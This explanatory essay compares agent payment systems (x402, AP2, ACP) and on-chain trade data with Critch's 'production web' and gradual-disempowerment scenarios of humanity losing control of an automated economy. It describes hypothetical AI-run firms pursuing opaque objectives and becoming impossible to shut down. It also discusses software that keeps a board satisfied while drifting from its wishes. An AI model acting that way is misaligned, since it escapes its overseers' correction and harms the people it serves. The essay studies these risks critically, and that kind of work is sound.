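# How much AI agents buy from and sell to each other, and what it says about machine-run economy scenarios

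## The production web story and the ideas behind it

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web, calling other services and paying for things. By late 2026, such agents could hold and spend money. Years earlier, some researchers who study how humanity might lose control to AI had described an economy of automated companies that buy from and sell to each other until they need nothing from people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called such a network a "production web". Now that agents make payments, the first steps of that story can be compared with records of real trade.

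Much of this trade uses a few older technologies. An API (application programming interface) is a set of fixed requests through which one program can get data or work from another, such as a weather forecast or a translated paragraph. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. *They're Blocky, But They're Good* (Birch, 2026) gives several examples, including Western Union's USDPT, which Anchorage Digital Bank issues on the Solana blockchain. A public blockchain is a shared list of transactions that many computers maintain and anyone can read.

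*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains why blockchains suit software better than banks do. A bank asks for a passport or a company registration, and an agent has neither. To use a blockchain, a program needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which it can generate itself. The public key works like an account number, and the secret key signs payments. Some blockchain networks also charge fees low enough for an agent to pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model, whereas payment processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage. But Xu also points out that agents in early 2026 still depended on a person who held the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

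### Critch's story

The name "production web" comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), a post built around several versions of one story. In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Technology companies turn it into a "management assistant", which reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that don't adopt the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

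The more automated a firm is, the faster it can close a deal, and mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities then begin to trade with one another. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms make everything they need and can run without input from any other company. One of them develops an engineering version of the software that can improve the management version. Within a few years, most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

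After that, people lose sight of what the companies are doing. Human-run banks are too slow for the deals, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and government auditors lose their paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. The courts offer no remedy, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers have more cheap goods than ever. Critch gives the firms opaque objectives left over from the early days of the software, though critics have asked why automated firms could not keep serving their owners. By the time people agree that those objectives conflict with human survival, no one can stop the factories, which are well defended and supply basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

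People are better off for most of this story, so cheap services and satisfied customers in 2026 are not evidence against it. The part about currency fits the present only loosely so far. Some agents do pay in digital tokens, but anyone can inspect the transactions on a public blockchain, while most banks keep theirs private. The blockchain record lists accounts and amounts but usually doesn't show who or what controls an account.

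### The variants

Critch then varies the details. In one variant, engineers automate their own work first, and the management software comes later. In another, some banks keep up by automating, and the production web companies take their business there. Regulators in this variant demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find no way to carry one out short of civil war.

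The fast variant is the closest to today's agent payments. On the first day, a fictional company called CoinMart introduces a currency, GasCoin, and gives away bargaining software to encourage transactions in it, which would raise its value. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run as software on a blockchain. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a cut in GasCoin. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Within a week of starting, most work out that better bargaining software would earn them more, and they buy computing power to develop it. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Within the first six months they also make deals with mining, construction and robotics companies, and work begins on large industrial facilities. In the second half of the year they add housing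 and farms, and hand out enough free goods that hardly anyone objects. In the second year three of them start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each taking about six hours to assemble.

Most of that story is far from anything in the payment records, but the first day is less far-fetched. CoinMart wants a high number of transactions before there is much to buy, and a real company promoting a payment system can want the same thing. A rising count of payments might then reflect the promotion more than the trade.

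### Why the order of the steps does not matter to Critch

All these versions end the same way, which Critch thinks is the important thing about them. He calls the underlying development a robust agent-agnostic process, where "agent" is used more broadly than above to mean any person, firm or program that acts. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up, so the process is robust. Different friends lead at different moments and the group still arrives, so the process is agent-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on who plays which part.

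In Critch's account, competitive pressure keeps an economy on course towards the production web. He treats it as a control loop, a mechanism that pushes a system back on track after a disturbance. If one firm keeps its human managers, a faster rival takes its customers, and the industry ends up automated anyway. If the banks refuse to speed up, the firms find another way to pay each other, and if the banks do speed up, the firms stay with them. Either way, software takes over the handling of money from people. Persuading, repairing or closing a single company therefore changes little. Critch still wants individual AI systems to have the right aims, but he argues that somebody also has to lower the competitive pressure or build ways for firms to cooperate under it.

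*TASRA* (2023), a catalogue of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes two channels for this pressure. Companies speed up by automating their own operations, and they speed up again by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies. Evidence of the second channel could appear in agent commerce. If a seller's software can close a sale in a second, a buyer who must wait for a manager's approval slows it down, so over time the seller has a reason to favour buyers who need no approval. Critch and Russell describe a handful of industries whose products feed one another in a closed loop. They argue that once such a loop exists, its members have no commercial reason to protect people, who are neither their workers nor their necessary customers. They compare the loop to a colony that at first depends on its home country and later grows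 independent enough to revolt.

Because the story allows its steps to happen in any order, it is hard to refute by pointing to a missing step. If agents in 2026 had kept using only banks and cards, that would have matched the variant with automated banks. A fair test has to examine what every version has in common: decisions pass from people to software, automated firms do more and more of their business with each other, and their need for anything from outside shrinks towards nothing.

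The control loop is also an assumption, and its strength probably varies by market. It works where speed and price decide who wins. Where a customer, an insurer or a law requires a responsible person, a slower firm that has one can keep its business. Critch responds with a variant in which strict countries give way to lax ones. This is plausible for some industries, but he illustrates it with a story and offers no measurements.

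### The ascended economy

Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys a car to take a child to football practice. Alexander then imagines software and robots replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, whenever that is profitable. An automated fund owns the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated firms. The resulting economy has mines, railways and factories and grows like any other, but it no longer serves anybody.

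Alexander then questioned how a closed loop could form, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade forever. The first companies had to sell to people. The next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on up the chain, so every company should trace back to some human want unless a loop forms by accident. People should also remain the shareholders of last resort, since a person put up the first money. Alexander thought accidents could happen, for instance if a hundred layers of companies each slightly misread what the layer below wanted. He did not expect this future, mainly because he thought a superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone had built such an economy.

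The economist Robert Murphy objected in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that the robots in the loop need steel, which is made from iron ore that someone owns. If people own the mines, the robots cannot multiply without their consent. This is a good objection to a loop that starts by accident and has to buy its materials. It is weaker against Critch's version, in which the owners keep consenting because the arrangement makes them richer until quite late.

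Alexander also asked why anyone would pay to set up a closed loop on purpose. Ten years later, Xu's proposed design goals include "closed loops" in which agents buy computing power and electricity with cryptocurrency they have earned, without a human financial intermediary. This is only a proposal, and such an agent would still have to find customers. But it weakens the reassuring idea that loops could only form by mistake.

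### Losing influence without a closed loop

The "gradual disempowerment" scenario, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, is a wider argument about economic control that does not depend on the production web. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises it. In the economic part of the scenario, AI systems replace human labour and then take over economic decisions, and people become irrelevant to how the economy runs. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner. An economy that depends on workers has to keep them healthy, trained and paid, and most people's spending money comes from wages. Once firms no longer need the labour, they have less reason to look after workers, and workers have less to spend on what firms produce.

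*Gradual disempowerment* and the production web make different predictions about trade. People could lose their economic influence even if automated firms kept trading with ordinary suppliers and customers and agents hardly paid each other. Little trade between agents would therefore be evidence against an early production web, but would provide little evidence about wages or influence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a related "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control declines. It attributes this to firms keeping the gains from automation and leaving others to bear the rare disasters.

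Jedlička's main complaint is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They barely mention voters, unions, regulators or frightened customers, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička examines two scenarios in depth, neither of them Critch's. Critch's stories do include resistance, but it always comes too late, so a reader who expects people to object earlier has reason to find the whole sequence of events less likely.

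### An early step or a niche?

Agent commerce could become enormous without coming any closer to a production web, which also requires a growing share of the trade to stay among the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, predicts a vast economy of agents that deal with each other faster than people can supervise. It also predicts that this economy will be highly "permeable", meaning that money, goods and shocks will pass freely between it and the human economy. The paper notes that a fully permeable agent economy would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy.

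The slow versions of Critch's story give no dates, so nobody can say they are late. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a related scenario with dates, in which language models handle business transactions as standard practice in many sectors by 2026, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and robots overtake people as the main producers and consumers after 2030. They present it as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast. The first stage is quite modest, since a model that handles a company's correspondence may still be serving human customers and managers.

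The commercial news is ambiguous in the same way. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Mastercard's head of product called the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for commerce by agents. Mastercard sells payment tools for agents, so it has an interest in this being true. Even if it is, an agent that buys shoes for its user is buying for a person, and probably from an ordinary shop.

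Agent commerce in 2026 may be the beginning of Critch's story, or a small part of an economy that people still run. On the early-step reading, the hard part is making agents able to pay at all, and they will start buying from other agents as speed begins to matter. On the niche reading, agents are a new way for people and companies to buy what they were already buying, and trade among agents is a sideline that may remain one.

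## Turning the story into something that can be counted

To compare Critch's story with data, a researcher has to break it into conditions and ask whether each one holds yet. Every version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* depends on five:

- Agents decide purchases. Software chooses what to buy, from whom and at what price, and no person reviews each choice.
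- Agents sell to agents, so software also makes the decisions on the other side of the deal.
- The trade includes physical inputs, since a network that traded only data and software could not run a factory.
- The network closes on itself, which means that its members buy less and less from anyone outside it.
- The owners can no longer stop it, even if they want to.

Payment data cover some of these conditions better than others. A payment record contains an amount, a time and two accounts. With enough records and a way to tell who holds the accounts, a researcher can estimate who trades with whom and how closed a network is. The goods are usually listed in an invoice or a catalogue, not the payment record. The record also rarely shows who made the decision, so an agent's purchase can look the same as one made by a person or a simple script.

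Payment records don't show whether an owner could have stopped a trade. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described on the podcast AXRP (2021) how people might lose that ability. In his scenario, they have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees and have no other way to get it done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose going back, and the system would be strong enough to resist. To find out before then whether they could still stop the trade, an owner would have to switch some agents off and see what stops working.

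### A grid for sorting transactions

Software can take over the buyer's side of a deal without taking over the seller's, so each transaction needs sorting twice.

On the buyer's side, purchases are sorted by who approved them. With human sign-off, a person approves each purchase before the money moves. With a standing budget, a person sets the amount and the rules in advance, and the agent buys within them without asking again. Sometimes nobody approves the purchase, for instance when an agent spends money it has earned and no person has set it a budget.

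A seller is an ordinary merchant if people decide what to sell and for how much, an automated service if software delivers to anyone who pays the posted price, and a deciding agent if software chooses whether to sell, to whom or at what price. An agent-to-agent transaction is a sale in which software agents decide on both sides and no person approves the individual sale.

Here is how six cases fit:

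| Who approved it | Ordinary merchant | Automated service | Another deciding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Shoes bought through a chatbot | | |
| Standing budget | | A wallet paying for an API call | An ad bid; an automated supplier deal; a sale in Project Deal |
| Nobody | A fictional DAO renting computers | | |

The shoe purchase is the simplest case. A chatbot finds a pair, the user presses "confirm" and a shop sends them. However much the chatbot did beforehand, a person made the final decision and an ordinary business made the sale.

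In the API case, an agent asks a web service for data and the service replies with a price. The agent signs a payment from its wallet (a blockchain account and the key that controls it) and receives the data. Many of these payments use x402, an open protocol that puts a stablecoin payment inside a web request. If the service charges everyone the same tenth of a cent, only the buyer's software makes a decision, so the purchase is not an agent-to-agent transaction.

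An ad bid is one example. An advertiser sets a budget for a campaign, and software bids for a space on a web page while the page loads. The publisher's software sets a minimum price and picks a buyer. Companies were trading advertising this way long before language models could pay for anything, so this part of the grid already contained many transactions before the current agents appeared.

How the supplier deal is classified depends on whether software or a person handles the sale. If a factory's purchasing software agrees a price for bolts with the supplier's sales software, within limits that both firms have set, the deal belongs in the same category as the ad bid. If the purchasing software deals with a salesperson instead, the deal goes in the column for ordinary merchants.

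In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) experiment, agents bargained over real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and its Claude models interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled in a chat channel for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake he would probably have caught if the agent had asked him first.

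In the last case, the DAOs in Critch's fast story rent computing power from human companies. If they pay with money they have earned, no person has approved the purchase, but the seller is still an ordinary business. So software can buy things without human approval even if it isn't part of a closed network.

Ad space, bolts and a snowboard all fall in the same cell, but only the bolts resemble anything in Critch's web of factories. A useful count would therefore also have to record what is being traded and the size of the budget. A budget of $100 for a week of haggling and one of $10 million a year to "maximise profit" are both standing budgets, but the person who sets the larger one delegates far more.

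### How much a sign-off is worth

The top row of the grid can make human control look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent compares two hundred suppliers and shows a manager three, and the manager picks one. The manager approved the purchase, but software ruled out 197 of the suppliers. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, calls this "agenda control" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He considers it the subtlest way to lose influence, because people never learn about the options the software left out.

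In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure such losses using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

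For example, a company might at first require both its head of purchasing and a finance officer to approve every order, so the minimal coalition is two people. If it then gives the finance officer's vote to an agent, which Moon and Boudreaux call "AI enfranchisement", the minimal coalition becomes one person and one agent. If it later lets the agent place orders below $10,000 alone, the minimal coalition for those orders contains no people. Moon and Boudreaux call removing people from decisions "human disenfranchisement". The third route in their model is agenda control.

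The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That definition also fits a small group of powerful people, so who belongs to the coalition matters as much as its size. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time, since no single change may look alarming. They also recommend checking whether these institutions could still restore human decisions if they had to.

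This would fill a gap in the payment data, but it requires companies to disclose their approval rules. Boudreaux also suggests simpler indicators, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many tasks the AI has authority over. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a low rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them. In June 2026 RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would use the model.

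### Self-containment

Whether a network is closing on itself is easier to express as a number. Self-containment is the share of what a group of automated firms or agents buys that comes from inside the group:

self-containment = purchases from inside the group ÷ all the group's purchases

In an invented example, four automated firms make machine parts, assemble robots, run warehouses and sell computing power. In one year they spend $100 million, counting wages as a purchase from outside. They pay $15 million of that to each other, so their self-containment is 15%. The other $85 million goes to everyone else, for things like steel, chips, electricity and staff.

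If business triples the next year, the firms spend $300 million, $45 million of it inside the group. Trade between them has tripled, but self-containment is still 15%. If they instead spend $100 million again, but $60 million of it inside the group, self-containment rises to 60%. That would be a step towards Critch's story even though the group had not grown.

The result also depends on who belongs to the group. Suppose $25 million of the group's original outside spending went to a steelmaker, which then automates and joins. The steelmaker brings $20 million of its own purchases, all from outside. The group now buys $40 million from inside out of $120 million, so self-containment rises from 15% to 33%, although nobody has changed what they buy. This rise matters because Critch expects the web to grow by absorbing newly automated firms, but a careful study would report it separately from a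 change in who buys from whom.

Even a high share does not make a group independent. A group at 95% might buy only its chips from outside, but if it cannot work without them, the chipmaker can still shut it down. Robert Murphy's objection about human-owned iron ore applies here. The ratio also leaves out sales, so a group that buys nearly everything from its own members may still depend on human customers for income.

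Circular payments are another problem. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found four clusters of x402 wallets that moved about $779,000, none of which left the clusters. The formula gives these clusters a self-containment of 100%, but the researchers class the payments as fictitious because they served no economic purpose. For other clusters, they calculate an "inflation factor", the total number of payments divided by the number that end outside the cluster. If the factor is F, the share of payments that stay inside is 1 − 1/F, so a factor of 10 means 90%. The highest factor was above 7,801, which means about 99.99% of payments stayed inside.

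This ratio is essentially self-containment, but it counts payments instead of dollars. Ling and colleagues treat a high value as a reason not to read the payments as independent trade. A real production web and a wallet operator paying itself could produce the same ratio. To tell them apart, a researcher would need evidence that the members have separate owners and that the payments buy goods or services.

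### Permeability and the sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, treat closure as something people might want. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. They classify these economies by permeability, which is how freely money and shocks cross the boundary, and by whether the economy was designed on purpose or emerged by accident as people adopted agents.

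They worry most about an accidental economy with high permeability. They warn that a crash like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to interacting trading programs, could happen among agents and spread to the human economy. One possible protection is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But they don't want to cut the agent economy off completely, because it would be useless to people if they could not exchange anything with it.

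So high self-containment is a sign of danger in Critch's story but may be a safety measure in a deliberately designed sandbox. The difference is whether people can still open and close the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, meaning that it results from many people's choices and no single company or government controls it. Closing a boundary that emerged by accident would therefore take agreement among many parties, which may be harder to get the more of them depend on the trade.

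The two measures can also change independently. A group of agents might buy almost everything from its own members and still cause a crisis outside the group by suddenly selling assets that people also hold, and purchase records would not show that risk.

### Counting payments, dollars and parties

The number of payments, their total value and the number of independent parties all measure a market's size, but they can rank markets very differently. A thousand API calls at a tenth of a cent each add up to one dollar, while a single order for steel might be worth $50,000.

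Honest trade can produce a high count too. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a case in which another agent offers a robot a nearby job, and the robot pays a third agent for information on whether the price is fair. One physical task leads to two payments, and more advisers would add more payments but no more physical work.

Ling and colleagues show how far the measures can diverge. On Base, a blockchain that carries many x402 payments, they counted 136.7 million payments between September 2025 and June 2026. The total value was $44.1 million, or about 32 cents per payment. The payments came from 491,587 wallets, but 112 of those wallets made more than half of them. When the researchers grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, they found that three operators made more than half of the payments.

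The number of payments is the easiest of the three to inflate, because one operator can pay itself millions of times and someone else often covers the network fee. Inflating the total value takes more capital, but the operator can reuse the same dollars. Creating wallets costs almost nothing, so the number of parties means little until someone works out who controls the wallets. That work can also undercount real customers, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of them may fund every wallet from one account, which on the blockchain looks much like one operator with thousands of fake customers.

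The most useful of these figures for Critch's story is the value of purchases between independently controlled firms, broken down by what they bought. A surge in tiny payments would show that software can make payments at low cost, which matters for the story's early steps, but not that factories had begun to supply each other.

### Could an automated firm still serve its owners?

Even a large and closed network would not prove that people had lost control of it. In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano argued that a firm whose software faithfully serves its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could. It would look like any other member in the trade records. He argued that competition explains why firms produce a lot but does not determine who gets the proceeds, and that if a firm stops benefiting its shareholders, its software must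 have been pursuing something else and should be fixed.

Christiano also doubted that looking after people would cost a firm much. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of their income while the average was 99%, their share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share would fall by about a third.

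Critch replied with a story about a company board. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without meeting first. The software warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and Critch points to competition law as one obstacle. He sees alignment as a matter of degree in which small shortfalls compound, so that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

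That arithmetic assumes that each error compounds the last and that nobody corrects any of them, which is the point in dispute. Christiano answered that software which keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment, so Critch had built the failure into his story. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the software started out only slightly misaligned and the board gave up an easy safeguard for speed. If a check-in takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the software was badly misaligned all along. Others asked why automated executives that served their boards well would not propose a truce themselves.

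The Decoder reported figures from Anthropic that bear on whether people drop check-ins. New users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software, let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. That fits Critch's prediction, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a switch from approving everything to stepping in when something went wrong. These people were writing code, with no rival boards pushing them to hurry, so the figures provide little evidence of how competition would affect the interruptions.

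*Project Deal* suggests that owners might not notice a problem. In two extra runs of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model, which got them worse prices. For example, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. This supports Critch's worry that owners may be satisfied even when their agents serve them badly. But the weaker agents lost money because they were less skilled, not because they had different aims, and a better model fixed the problem, as Christiano would expect.

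Christiano's objection therefore holds against any argument from volume alone, but Critch's reply gives a reason to keep watching as volume grows. If Christiano is right, profits will keep reaching the owners after a sale and agents will stop when an owner tells them to, whereas Critch's account implies that owners will gradually give up the checks they need to know whether either is still true.

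## How an agent pays, and where a person approves

An owner who wants to check a purchase needs the agent to stop and ask before it pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides for this step and keeps signed proof that a person approved. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets whoever sets up the agent decide whether to require approval. This also limits the evidence, because the payments that outsiders can count most easily come with no record of who approved them.

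### An x402 payment, step by step

When a browser asks for a page that doesn't exist, the web server replies with the code 404, "Not Found". Code 402 means "Payment Required". According to Visa, engineers reserved it in 1997 for a day when paying for a page would be routine. Card fees made small payments uneconomic, so websites turned to advertising.

CoinGecko, a company that sells cryptocurrency price data, now uses the code to charge one cent per request, as described in Coinbase's *CoinGecko turns crypto market data into an onchain, pay‑per‑use utility with x402*. An agent that buys one of these prices goes through roughly the following steps, condensed from the twelve in Coinbase's *x402*, the project's public code repository:

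1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server, as a browser would request a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each option gives an amount, a token, a blockchain, the seller's account and a time limit. The sample in the x402 specification asks for 10,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. A unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is one cent. The time limit is 60 seconds.
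3. The agent's software picks an option, signs an authorisation for the payment and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and records them on the blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount, the expiry time and whether the details match the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to make sure it would go through.
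5. If the checks succeed, the server prepares the data.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
7. The server sends the data, along with a receipt that includes the transaction's identification number.

Settlement takes about a second and is final, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*, so a seller must refund a buyer by sending a new payment. A seller can check and settle payments itself, but using a facilitator saves it from connecting to a blockchain.

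The authorisation in step 3 works like a cheque that expires after about a minute. Kim, Britz and Knott (2020) set out the format in *ERC-3009*, also known as EIP-3009. The authorisation contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which it is valid, and a random number that the payer uses only once. The token's program on the blockchain checks the signature and the times, confirms that the payer has not used the number before, and then moves the money.

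In an ordinary blockchain transfer, the payer submits the transaction and pays the network fee, usually in the blockchain's own currency. With a signed authorisation, anyone can submit the transfer and pay the fee. In x402 the facilitator does both, so an agent needs only USDC. The facilitator cannot redirect the money or take more than the agent authorised, because the signature would no longer match. Because the authorisations carry random numbers rather than sequential ones, an agent can sign many payments at once and none will fail for arriving out of order.

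None of these steps requires a person. The x402 specification leaves budgets to the developers of the buyer's software, and whoever or whatever controls the wallet's key can sign. A developer could make the wallet ask its owner before every signature, and the seller would notice only a delay. More often, the wallet has limits set in advance. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers agent wallets with spending limits and expiring permissions, which amount to a standing budget.

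With a 60-second time limit, an owner can press "yes" but hardly has time to compare sellers. This is a small version of the pressure Critch and Russell describe, in which fast firms prefer partners who don't wait for a manager. But sellers choose the limit, and few owners would want to approve a one-cent purchase anyway. The pressure would matter more if sellers set similar limits on expensive orders.

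### The cost of a one-cent purchase

Xu cites a card fee of about 30 cents. At that rate, CoinGecko would lose about 29 cents on each one-cent sale.

Coinbase runs a facilitator that handles 1,000 blockchain transactions a month for free, then charges the seller a tenth of a cent for each additional one. At that rate, CoinGecko would keep 0.9 cents of each one-cent sale. The facilitator also covers the network fee, so neither side pays it directly, according to Coinbase's *Facilitator*.

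Coinbase's fee is a tenth of a cent, which takes the entire price if a service charges a tenth of a cent per call. Coinbase therefore also offers batch settlement, in which the buyer deposits money and signs a voucher for each call, and the seller claims thousands of vouchers in one transaction. For 1,000 calls worth $1 in total, the deposit and the claim together cost a fifth of a cent.

Cards can handle small purchases too if the buyer pays for many at once. An agent that expects to make 1,000 calls to CoinGecko could buy $10 of credit by card, and the fixed fee would be only 3% of the price. The agent would need an account and enough future purchases to use up the credit. With x402, an agent can make a single one-cent purchase from a seller it may never use again. It needs no account, subscription or API key, as Cloudflare pointed out in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and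 support for x402 transactions*.

The saving becomes a smaller share of the price as purchases grow. Thirty cents is 0.3% of the price of a $100 pair of shoes, and a fixed fee hardly matters on a $50,000 order of steel. So low fees give agents a reason to use stablecoins for data and software, but not for the physical goods that a production web would need.

### What the public record shows and omits

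The public record of an x402 payment shows the amount, the time, the token, the paying and receiving accounts, and the account that submitted the transaction. Analysts know which accounts the main facilitators use, so they find x402 payments by looking at the submitting account.

The record omits the web address and the description of the goods because they are part of the web request, which only the buyer, the seller and the facilitator see. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that the signed authorisation covers the payee and the amount but not the item. They treat this mainly as a security problem, but it also means researchers have to work out from other sources what each seller offers.

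The record also doesn't show whether an AI made the purchase. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, Noah Hodge (2026) notes that scheduled jobs, load tests, people paying themselves and AI agents all look the same in the record. People can use x402 too. The specification suggests that websites could use it to sell single articles or videos.

Adding a label would not solve this, because a script could attach an "AI" label to its payments and an agent could leave the label off. A signature proves that a particular key was used, but not how the decision to use it was made. AP2 calls a participant "agentic" if a language model handles its communication. That definition is useful, but it can't be checked from a blockchain because it depends on software running on somebody's computer.

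Coinbase's facilitator can add codes that identify the application and any intermediary involved in a payment. These codes help trace the software that arranged the purchase, but the same application may serve agents, scripts and people. Owners can also list their agents in public registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest such effort, ERC-8004, on three blockchains. ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026, but many were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one live service. Registration is voluntary, so an unlisted account may still belong to an agent.

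Analysts therefore have to guess from behaviour which buyers are agents. Hodge's test for likely agents looks for small payments of varying size. Its strict version also requires several months of activity and either a registration or more than one seller. But as Hodge acknowledges, an agent that repeatedly buys one service at one price would look like a script. A script that buys from several services could also pass for an agent.

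Even the number of payments may become harder to interpret. Circle offers a service that collects signed x402 payments and settles only the net amounts. If one company owes another $3 and is owed $2, only $1 moves. Hodge describes x402 as the only one of four agent payment systems whose full volume is visible on a blockchain, but that becomes less true as more sellers use netting or batches. A fall in recorded transactions might then mean either less trade or more efficient settlement.

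### Signed approval in AP2

Google designed AP2 for agents that shop on a person's behalf. It is meant to prove to the shop and the payment companies that the person authorised the purchase. AP2 does not move money itself and can work with different payment methods, including x402.

The proof consists of two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. It contains a short code computed from the order's contents (a hash), so nobody can use the same mandate to pay for different goods. An x402 authorisation has no such link to the item.

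AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to create these mandates. In the first, used when the buyer is present, the shop sends the agent a signed copy of the final order. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model. The buyer reads the order there and approves it by signing, which creates a record that both sides can check later.

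If the person will be absent when the agent buys, they approve a set of limits in advance. *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide from the European payments company Worldline, gives the example of someone who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers on the day they go on sale, as long as they cost less than €250. In version 0.2 of the protocol, the approved limits include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent signs the final order with its own key and sends it with the person's approval. The shop and the payment companies then check that the order is within the limits, and they must use ordinary code for this, not a language model. The agent may not use the same approval for another order unless it has received a rejection for the first.

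That is a narrow standing budget. A person could sign a mandate with much looser limits and it would be just as valid, so a researcher would have to read the mandate to know how much the person had delegated.

After a purchase, the agent, the shop and the payment companies can keep their mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, but these records are not public. AP2 version 0.2 doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another, so if agents started hiring other agents to buy things, there would be no standard way under AP2 to trace each purchase back to the person who authorised it. AP2 can cover sales with agents on both sides, since the shop can use a language model too, but its rules still start from a person's approval.

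### Checkout inside a chatbot

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, is mainly for purchases from ordinary shops. Worldline's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a typical purchase in ChatGPT. The shop supplies a product list. When a user decides to buy something, ChatGPT requests a checkout from the shop, which works out the taxes and delivery options. After seeing the full price, the user can either stop the sale or confirm the details and choose a stored payment method.

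ChatGPT then requests a single-use payment token from a payment processor, so the shop does not receive a reusable card number. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* restricts the token to one shop and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. These restrictions limit the damage if someone steals the token or the software makes an error. The shop can also refuse particular agents or transactions.

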